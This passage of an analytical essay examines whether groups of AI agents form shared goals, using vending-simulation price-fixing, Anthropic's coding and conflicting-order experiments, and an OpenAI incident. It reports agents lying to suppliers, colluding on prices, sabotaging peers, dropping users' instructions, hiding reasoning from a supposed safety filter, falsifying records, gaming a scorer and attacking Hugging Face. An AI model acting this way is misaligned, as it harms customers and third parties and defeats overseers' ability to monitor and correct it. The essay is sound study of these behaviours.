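Agents could also win without such tactics. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) bases this account on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had a stake in the result but was citing Andon Labs.

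Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. In one run, it considered whether accepting a pricing proposal would be collusion and whether a competitor might report it. It reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to exchange messages, then accepted the proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Some agents also agreed to divide the market among themselves.

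Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, in which it finished last, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

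Because of these differences, one can largely predict which agents will propose a price agreement and which will join by knowing which models are present. The agents' individual habits therefore explain a good deal of the behavior without assuming that the group has goals of its own.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed, and Andon Labs counted how many agreements, or truces, each model broke across all runs.

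| Model | Final balance in the Arena | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Reece (2026), recapping a report by the news site TechCrunch, describes one of the betrayals. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

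Opus 5 recognised in its reasoning that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. According to TechRepublic, it later proposed price floors anyway, and arrangements in which each seller would take different products. A model that joins more agreements has more chances to break one, so the number of broken agreements doesn't measure how reliably each model kept them.

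Opus 5 also set the single-player record that month, with an average balance of $11,181.87. Those runs had no competitors, so neither price agreements nor betrayals can have contributed to the figure. TechRepublic mistakenly reports it as coming from the competition between agents.

### Nine runs out of 12 against four

Five Arena runs are too few to establish that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations with other businesses it keeps for internal tests. Fable 5 formed cartels (groups of sellers that agree on prices) in nine of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in four of 12.

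Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There were 13 cartels in 24 runs. If the model made no difference, the probability that exactly k of them would fall among Fable 5's 12 runs is

P(k) = C(12, k) × C(12, 13 − k) / C(24, 13)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 9 this gives 0.0436. Adding the probabilities for 10, 11 and 12 gives 0.0498. Splits that are equally uneven in the other direction double the total, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

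Chance would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in ten, which doesn't meet the usual threshold of one in 20. A one-sided test, which counts only splits in which Fable 5 colludes more, would just meet it. Andon Labs had some reason to expect Fable 5 to collude more, because the five Arena runs came first. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Part of the difference may come from how many emails the models send. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to reach an agreement. But the share of those emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

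### Anthropic's pricing game

The Arena is so complex that it is hard to tell what sustains an agreement. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a simpler experiment with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one seller wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

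Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by watching each other, without an explicit agreement.

Matching prices are weaker evidence than written minimums. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition, though a much lower one, and Anthropic doesn't report the level at which prices settled or the number of runs. Agents that run on the same model and see the same board may also calculate the same price without agreeing on it. Anthropic presents the experiment as an example of what happens when agents act alike.

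Similar models can't be the whole explanation for price agreements, however, because agents in the Arena reached them with agents running on other developers' models. In July, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI all took part. The Arena's agents colluded without anyone suggesting it, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that their buyers colluded only when a prompt encouraged it. Those buyers worked for different principals under explicit rules, whereas the Arena's agents were told that the most profitable would survive.

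### Why individual profit is enough

Anthropic's experiment is a version of the Bertrand game, a standard model in economics. Several sellers offer the same product at the same cost. They set their prices at the same time, and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. If sellers tie for the lowest price, they share the customers equally.

If sellers set their prices only once, competition drives the price down to cost. At any noticeably higher price, any seller can win all the customers by charging a penny less.

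Repetition changes this. Suppose that n sellers make a total profit of Π per round at some high price, so that each earns Π/n. They all follow the same rule: charge the high price until somebody undercuts it, then sell at cost forever. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a seller places today on a dollar it will earn in the next round. Keeping to the high price is then worth

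Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller that undercuts takes almost the whole of Π once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ must be at least 2/3 with three sellers and at least 7/8 with eight, because each seller in the larger group has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's.

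Using the prices from the July round, suppose three sellers buy drinks at $1.50 and customers buy 30 bottles a day. At $2.15, each seller sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. A seller that drops to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day, then nothing once the others respond. If the agreement would otherwise have lasted three days, keeping to it would have earned the seller $19.50. A seller that values next week's money almost as much as today's should therefore keep to the agreement.

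Each of these sellers pursues only its own profit, yet together they hold the price up as effectively as a single owner of all the machines would. A seller gives up no profit by joining in the punishment, since it couldn't earn anything by charging more while its competitors charge cost price.

The calculation shows that sellers can sustain a high price, but not that they will reach one. They can also sustain low prices if everyone expects them. Sellers need some way to settle on the same high price, which may be why Anthropic's agents wrote down their minimum prices so quickly once they could talk privately.

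Price agreements are harder to keep when agents know which day is the last. Nobody can punish an agent for undercutting on the last day of the year, so every seller should undercut then. Keeping to the agreement the day before therefore can't prevent undercutting on the last day, so every seller should undercut that day too, and the same reasoning extends back through the whole year. Agents that don't reason this far ahead may still cooperate for months.

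### When the goal is to beat the others

The Arena's prompt sets profit relative to competitors as the goal, which weakens price agreements much more than a known final day does. Three equal sellers earn the same as each other whether they all keep to a high price or fight a price war in which none of them earns anything. In the example above, a seller that undercuts the others gets $19.20 ahead and keeps that lead through the price war that follows. So if sellers care only about their lead, no discount factor makes the agreement worth keeping.

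Agents with a purely relative goal should therefore propose agreements in order to break them. Sol proposed a price of $2.15 and then charged $2.14, which fits this prediction, and the goal in its prompt is enough to explain its behavior.

The agreements that lasted are harder to explain this way. After Opus 4.8 raised its prices in May, it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly" with both its partners. It may have paid more attention to its bank balance than to its rank. If its prompt matched the one Anthropic published, several agents could survive the year, so two sellers could also gain by cooperating against a third.

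Opus 4.8 also set high prices when they did not benefit it. Andon Labs reports that it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". An agent with this habit would appear to be keeping to a price agreement even if the agreement had no influence on it.

### What would point to a group goal

A group that steered towards high prices for their own sake would behave differently from sellers that want profit, but only in certain situations.

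| Situation | Each agent wants its own profit | Each agent wants to beat the others | The group steers towards high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents have just agreed on a price | Each keeps to it while future sales are worth more than one very good day | Each undercuts as soon as it can | Each keeps to it |
| The last day of the year | Each undercuts | Each undercuts | Each still keeps to it |
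| A seller charges less than agreed | The others punish it if this will restore their profits | The others punish it if this hurts it more than them | The others punish it even at a lasting loss |
| A member runs out of money | The others let it fail and take its customers | The others let it fail | The others support it if that keeps the agreement alive |

The most informative of these would be an agent punishing a competitor at a loss to itself. Suppose a competitor breaks the agreement, and the agent responds by spending its savings on a price war in the last week of the year, too late to earn the money back. Its own profit wouldn't explain that. The result would be clear only if the agents were rewarded for their own balance alone, because an agent that wants to beat the others gains from any price war that costs a competitor more than it costs the agent.

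Opus 4.8 came closest to this when it threatened a competitor that had dropped below the agreed price. It wrote that "Eastport would bleed out first" in a price war, because Opus 4.8 and another seller, Jordan, had larger reserves. It asked the competitor to restore its prices and promised to hold its own. A seller protecting its profits would write the same message, since the threat cost no money and would increase Opus 4.8's earnings if it worked.

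The Arena lets agents send each other money, so they could also have supported struggling members. Instead, Fable 5 and the early version of Mythos Preview each reportedly planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A group could keep prices high by controlling a weak member, but in both cases the controlling agent was the one that stood to gain.

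The broken agreements are more direct evidence against a group goal. The three models broke 14 agreements in July, mostly by returning to what paid them individually. The agents kept making new agreements, as a group might if it returned to its aim after every setback, but each new agreement also gave every agent another chance to undercut the rest. The agent that broke the most agreements also proposed new ones.

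If one agent breaks a price agreement, the others may still share a goal. Andon Labs could test for this by checking whether the agents that kept the agreement tried to restore it without the one that broke it, and whether they did so even when it cost them money.

Agents can also abandon cooperation together. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Because the result was bad for all of them, correlated behaviour explains the shared timing better than a group goal does.

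### Did the agents think it was a game?

Many of the agents knew they were in a simulation, so they may not behave the same way in real markets. Fixing prices for imaginary customers harms nobody, and some agents reasoned this way. Fable 5, for example, considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder rejects the comparison with people who play video games, because it is less clear that models reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that restrains them. A person who steals a car in a game knows that real cars are different, but a model sees only text in both cases. A model that mistook a real shop for a test might behave as it did in the Arena.

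This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the agents would fix prices in a real market. Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud is more informative. It refused even when Andon Labs tried to make it commit the fraud, which would have been just as imaginary as the price-fixing, so knowing about the simulation did not remove all its restraint. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. Price agreements and small lies are harder to detect than outright fraud.

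Awareness of the simulation also made some agents more careful. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what penalties the designers might have programmed, and it turned down one agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds, writing that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Penalties that agents believe are real might therefore prevent some price agreements, but an agent that refuses only to avoid being caught may collude once it decides nobody is watching.

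The objection casts more doubt on how often agents would collude in real markets than on why they colluded in the Arena, because an agent that treats the Arena as a game is still trying to win it, which is its assigned goal. Anthropic's real shop can't show whether the same models would collude over real money, because its agents worked together and had no competing agent to make an agreement with.

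## Anthropic's experiments with coding teams and conflicting orders

The pricing game was one of several experiments that Anthropic published together in August 2026. In others, agents had to work as a team or carry out conflicting orders. Each group of agents ran on a single Claude model, so correlated behaviour could explain much of what they did. But in some runs with conflicting orders, the agents agreed to settle their dispute by a method nobody had suggested to them, and the losers dropped their users' instructions.

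### Building a game in 12 hours

Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

Agents added work to the game by opening pull requests, proposals to merge their changes into the main version of the code. Anthropic measured the merge rate, the share of these that the team had merged by the end of a run. The merge rate fell as teams grew, most steeply with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the runs with 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

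A high merge rate doesn't prove that agents worked together, because agents that stay out of each other's files have nothing to conflict over. Anthropic therefore also calculated a code-sharing score. If o is the share of a file that an agent wrote, then 1 − o is the share that other agents wrote. The score averages 1 − o across the agent's files and gives each file the weight o:

code sharing = Σ o(1 − o) / Σ o

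An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that wrote 20% of each of five files scores 0.8.

By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. They merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with comparatively more code sharing, though code sharing was low for every model.

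An agent that is trying to get its own pull request merged has good reason to avoid files that others are changing, so agents could divide the code this way without a group goal. The games provide little evidence about coordination. With every model, they were bad games that didn't run at human speed and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and their need for human direction.

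### Whether a leader helps

Anthropic also varied the teams' instructions. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the kinds of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Changing the prompt made little difference, much as Seymour Cash had made little difference to Anthropic's shop.

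Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, had more success with a leader. In one of their simulations, four to 16 researchers each had their own agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small to run every job. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

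The researchers then added a leader, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. This improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent.

When agents placed a shared food order or booking, however, letting only a leader complete it made almost no difference. These runs usually failed because an agent completed the order before reading its messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for running them again. A leader may therefore help mainly when a team lacks someone to set priorities, though naming an agent chief executive doesn't give it knowledge of what would make a fantasy game good.

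The results from leaderless teams are also evidence against a group goal. In another of the simulations, four agents each had a software fix to merge before a deadline, without enough time to merge them all. Paliskara and colleagues checked pairs of merged fixes to see whether the more valuable one had gone first. It had in 19–49% of pairs for the teams and 97–100% for a single agent. A random order would get half of the pairs right, so the teams showed no sign of working towards the most valuable release. Each agent was assigned to get its own user's fix merged, which is enough to explain what they did.

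Agents coordinated better when their work did not depend on each other's. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, with a forum for sharing ideas and a separate agent to judge the findings. Without instructions to do so, the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search, which served the goal they had been assigned. Running on Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were outside the parts of the programs that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

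### When identical reasoning looks like a plan

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work at the same time. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop".

If 18 out of 30 people had done this, an observer would reasonably conclude that they had talked. The strength of that evidence depends on a ratio:

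P(same name | agreement) / P(same name | no agreement)

The bottom number is tiny for people, who have many names to choose from and think of different ones, but it can be large for copies of a model. If the 30 agents chose independently, the result suggests that each copy had about a 60% chance of picking this name. Two copies with no contact would then both pick it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The closer the ratio is to 1, the weaker the match is as evidence of an agreement. Here the match even counts against a plan, since a team that had agreed on how to work would have needed the branch only once.

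Contact between agents did not always make their work more varied. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could translate its own code. The agents could have told each other what they were doing, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Identical choices do more damage when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

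Each agent had a reason to ask more often, to get its own jobs in ahead of the others. One agent doing this alone might have gained, but because all of them reasoned the same way, they swamped the system they all needed. From outside, this would look like a coordinated attack on the system. A group trying to get its jobs done would have slowed down or taken turns, so individual incentives and correlated behaviour predict this run better than a group goal does.

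Anderson argues that such failures are dangerous even though they are unplanned. If something in a shared environment makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to every copy at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family.

### Facts that only one agent has

Agents that reason alike may still know different things, and a group has to combine that knowledge to act on it. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists have long used with human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the worse option. Each agent also knows facts that the others don't, which together would show that the other option is better.

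Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A majority required at least three of the four votes. If all four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, so some of the models did clearly worse in groups than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the facts were not too hard to understand. As in human groups, members either never mentioned the decisive facts or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

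Telling agents to trust each other more would not solve the problem. In a related test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents need to reject false reports without dismissing a decisive fact just because only one member has it. In the AI Village, too much trust led agents to spend four days searching for a contact list that never existed.

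Most of these models would have trouble pursuing a group goal that depended on pooling facts scattered among members. Mythos 5 had much less trouble pooling them. This difficulty wouldn't affect a goal that needs only what every member already knows.

### Three orders for one program

In the experiment with contradictory orders, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to a server that ran a Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, did not mention the others, and gave them four hours. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

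All the models quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and the sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents locked each other out of the server, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or agreed on another solution. The rest were unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours.

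The 98% figure is based on how the conflicts ended, and some were far from peaceful before that. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed its actions. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off its peers' access. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

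The agents' assigned goals explain the sabotage, because each agent had been told to do work that the others kept undoing. The agents mistakenly believed that the others were hostile, which made the conflict worse. In experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents likewise had separate requests for one program, and telling them that they had a peer did not help significantly. An agent may also need to know the other's orders. In many of the truces, Anthropic's agents worked out what the others had been told to do. They explained the conflict in notes or in the code's history, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

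How readily agents interfere with each other also depends on the model. In the simulation with a shared computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues used another Claude model to judge how often agents stopped or shrank a peer's job without consent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with such interference usually achieved more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it. Each agent may simply have been freeing up budget for its own user, so the higher totals do not show that agents were sacrificing some jobs for the good of the group.

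### An accident in a shared directory

A similar conflict had already happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems. A fault in the scaffold sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for instance by disguising them.

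The agents' assigned goals were compatible, since one agent solving a problem did not stop another from doing so, which makes this a case of miscoordination. The shared limit may have given each agent a reason to want fewer agents sharing it. Their efforts to stay running are weak evidence that they wanted to survive, because an agent has to be running to finish its work.

Some agents decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" in their reasoning because they thought a filter was searching it for keywords and shutting them down. No such filter was behind the shutdowns, and the agents were fighting each other, though many agents hiding their reasoning at once would look like a group resisting oversight. Their willingness to evade what they took for a safety measure is worrying even without a group goal.

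Anthropic found the case by automatically monitoring its internal use of the model. It calls such conflicts very rare and had observed only this one. The account mentions no truce, although the same model nearly always reached one in the later experiment. Agents can't reach a truce with a peer if they blame a filter for the peer's actions, so the 98% truce rate may not hold where the cause of the trouble is harder to see.

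### The performance contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled among themselves which language to use. They proposed a contest, measured how well the program performed in each language, and let the winner take over the code. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent using Rust won. The agents with orders to use Go and TypeScript accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

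The Rust agent had been biased towards Rust. It expected to win a comparison of speed and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also looked for measures that would seem fair to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so.

Testing this case against the five signs requires naming a possible goal for the group. The best candidate is to produce a program in one language, with the language chosen by a rule that all three members accepted. A group with this goal would not resume the conflict after the result or let one member take over by force.

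Nobody assigned that goal, since each agent's order named one language and included nothing about a contest. Anthropic calls the contest emergent, but the agents' willingness to settle may have come from their training. In a LessWrong post about Anthropic's study, a reader guesses that the company deliberately trains its models to cooperate. If so, each agent brought that habit to the team.

The losers clearly gave up their own task, and unlike the agents that abandoned their work for AI supremacy, they did so without researchers giving them the idea. Their agreement to the contest is easy to explain. Three equally strong agents each have at most a one in three chance of winning a fight, and less if some fights never end, while a fair contest gives each exactly one in three. The Rust agent could expect better odds than that, and the others could also gain if they thought they were losing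 the fight.

It is harder to explain this way why the Go agent accepted defeat. Once the results were in, it had nothing to gain from honoring the contest, while another round of sabotage might still have succeeded. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal should have broken the agreement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it undercut its partners in the Arena. The proposed group goal predicts the concession better than the agents' orders alone, which do not predict it.

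However, the agents' individual tendencies could explain this equally well. If each copy of Mythos 5 tends to keep its promises, or to put a working server above its own order, all three will honour the result even without a group goal. A contest between agents on different models would better distinguish the two explanations, especially if one of those models usually kept fighting when its peers were copies of itself.

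The evidence is weaker for the two remaining signs. The agents changed their approach when sabotage failed, and more than one of them took part. But the sabotage served their separate orders, so the contest looks more like a new aim than a new way to pursue an old one. Anthropic describes no obstacle that arose after the agents agreed, though an experimenter could create one by making the contest end in a tie. A group trying to reach a settlement would look for another way to decide, whereas agents that still wanted their own language would treat the tie as a reason to resume the conflict.

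The same three agents also stayed throughout each episode, so nobody knows whether the agreement would have outlasted them. Anthropic could test this by replacing the losing Go agent with one that runs on a different model, giving it the original order and access to the record of the contest, and checking whether it respects the result.

The contest therefore meets the first two signs, with some doubt about the role of training, and the fifth only in part. The group made a decision that nobody had assigned, but that falls short of a sustained goal. The contest is still stronger evidence than the AI Village's Global Data Mosaic, because these agents had something to lose by cooperating.

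Settling the conflict with a speed test also had a downside for the users, because someone who asked for Go may have had reasons the test ignores, such as a staff that knows the language. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can resist correction by people even though each member alone would accept it. Anderson also describes a dilemma for developers, because agents should stick to their own task rather than a group's, but not so stubbornly that they take extreme measures. The Mythos 5 agents avoided further sabotage by dropping two of the three orders.

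The agents might also have become harder to correct. The test would be how they responded if the Go agent's user repeated the order after the contest. If the Go agent told the user about the agreement and then followed the user's decision, the contest would have been a temporary arrangement between agents that still accepted human control. If all three agents worked to protect the result against the user's wishes, that would be much stronger evidence that they had a goal of their own.

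## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Each of Anthropic's contests over a programming language involved only three agents and was settled within hours. In July 2026, a far larger group of agents at OpenAI spent days on a shared aim that nobody had given them. This is the strongest documented case for a group goal, because hundreds of agents divided up the work, some risked their own tasks for the shared aim, and outside investigators could read their reasoning.

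*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day, 26 August, along with a longer technical report.

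### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI uses to measure what its models can do. OpenAI ran the test internally, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In each exercise, the agent had to use a given weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and intended each to work alone.

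About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, according to its technical report.

Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate the share at 30–40%. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents on a shared service for installing software and began leaving messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

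Within hours, these agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they looked for a general way to deceive the scorer. While looking for one, some agents falsified parts of their own records, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

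OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

### A founder and its successor

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for ideas. The message was barely intelligible out of context, yet other agents understood it and replied. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same model with similar tasks already shared much of the context. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

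About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger budget. It asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the second agent could take over the research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent thanked the founder and decided to delegate, reasoning that it should not "own everything".

The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July but had fallen to 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found nine that had received work originating with the successor.

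With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. Even at 17%, one agent would have influenced the work of about 200 others. That agent had no formal authority, unlike Seymour Cash, the manager that Anthropic appointed for its shop. But 21 of the 30 agents had received nothing from it, so the group had several centres rather than a single commander.

Other agents specialised too, some in looking for credentials and others in building tools or tracking technical faults. During the attack, a few coordinators assigned newcomers to lines of work, and many newcomers joined one without much thought about whether it would help with their own exercise.

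### Rules for holding and vetoing work

The agents often depended on the same files and machines, so they developed conventions to avoid interfering with each other's work. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, veto a proposal or call for a stop.

In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only the owner would make changes. It looked up how a colleague had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and promised to leave the file alone.

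The rules also failed at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent had ignored several requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's queue.

Agents sometimes treated a message from a peer as permission from a person. One agent had reasoned that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, apparently forgetting its doubts. In other cases, deference to peers restrained the agents. One that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to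 what was happening, but none did.

Much of the work was duplicated, as the successor complained. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without knowing of each other. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox. The similarity between the models can explain why two agents had the same idea, but the later mailboxes spread because other agents saw the second one and set up their own.

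On 13 July, agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Within a few hours, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied. They are more confident that a lone agent could not have carried out some of the experiments, because these required one agent to end its run while others watched.

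### Agents that risked their own runs

The riskiest experiments could crash the agent that performed them or ruin its result. The successor put several long-running agents in charge of recruiting volunteers for them, preferably agents with little budget left.

In an early case, an agent agreed to a test, announced it and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the test, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. Another agent promised to take part in an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. A fellow agent replied that its own run was worthless anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appealed to fairness in its reasoning and decided to keep its promise, though the investigators are not certain that it did.

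Many volunteers believed that they had already lost. An agent that had seen the calculated flag described itself as "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. This makes the sacrifices less impressive than they sound. Suppose that an agent thinks it has a chance p of passing if it carries on, and that an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of m other agents by d each. If it gives another agent's success a weight w relative to its own, it should volunteer when

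w × m × d > p

If the experiment would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, m × d is 3. An agent with a 30% chance of passing should volunteer only if w is above 0.1. For an agent that puts its chance at 0.3%, w only has to be above 0.001. A poisoned agent's sacrifice is therefore evidence that it gave the others some weight, but perhaps very little.

An agent with no concern for the others (w = 0) should never volunteer, however poor its own prospects. Some volunteers had noticed that volunteering went against their own interests. One described its experiment as altruistic because it would never see the result. Another still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run.

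Not every agent was as willing to risk its own task. One agent was the first to propose an experiment on the scorer, which others then tried at their own risk. It prepared a more ambitious version for the end of its own run, but minutes before submitting, it decided that the benefit did not justify the risk to its task and removed the experiment.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each. They relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and select passages. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident.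 The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have spotted any.

The founder and its successor both called themselves PHASEONE, after their exercise, each with a different ending. Until their third visit, the investigators thought the word meant a phase of some joint project. This misunderstanding matters when judging how organised the group was, because they had mistaken an agent's name for part of a plan.

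They also had the analysts search every transcript for large joint projects and team structures, but had time to read only a little of the results. The estimate that the successor sent 10% of assignments is rough because it compares figures from two different ways of identifying an assignment.

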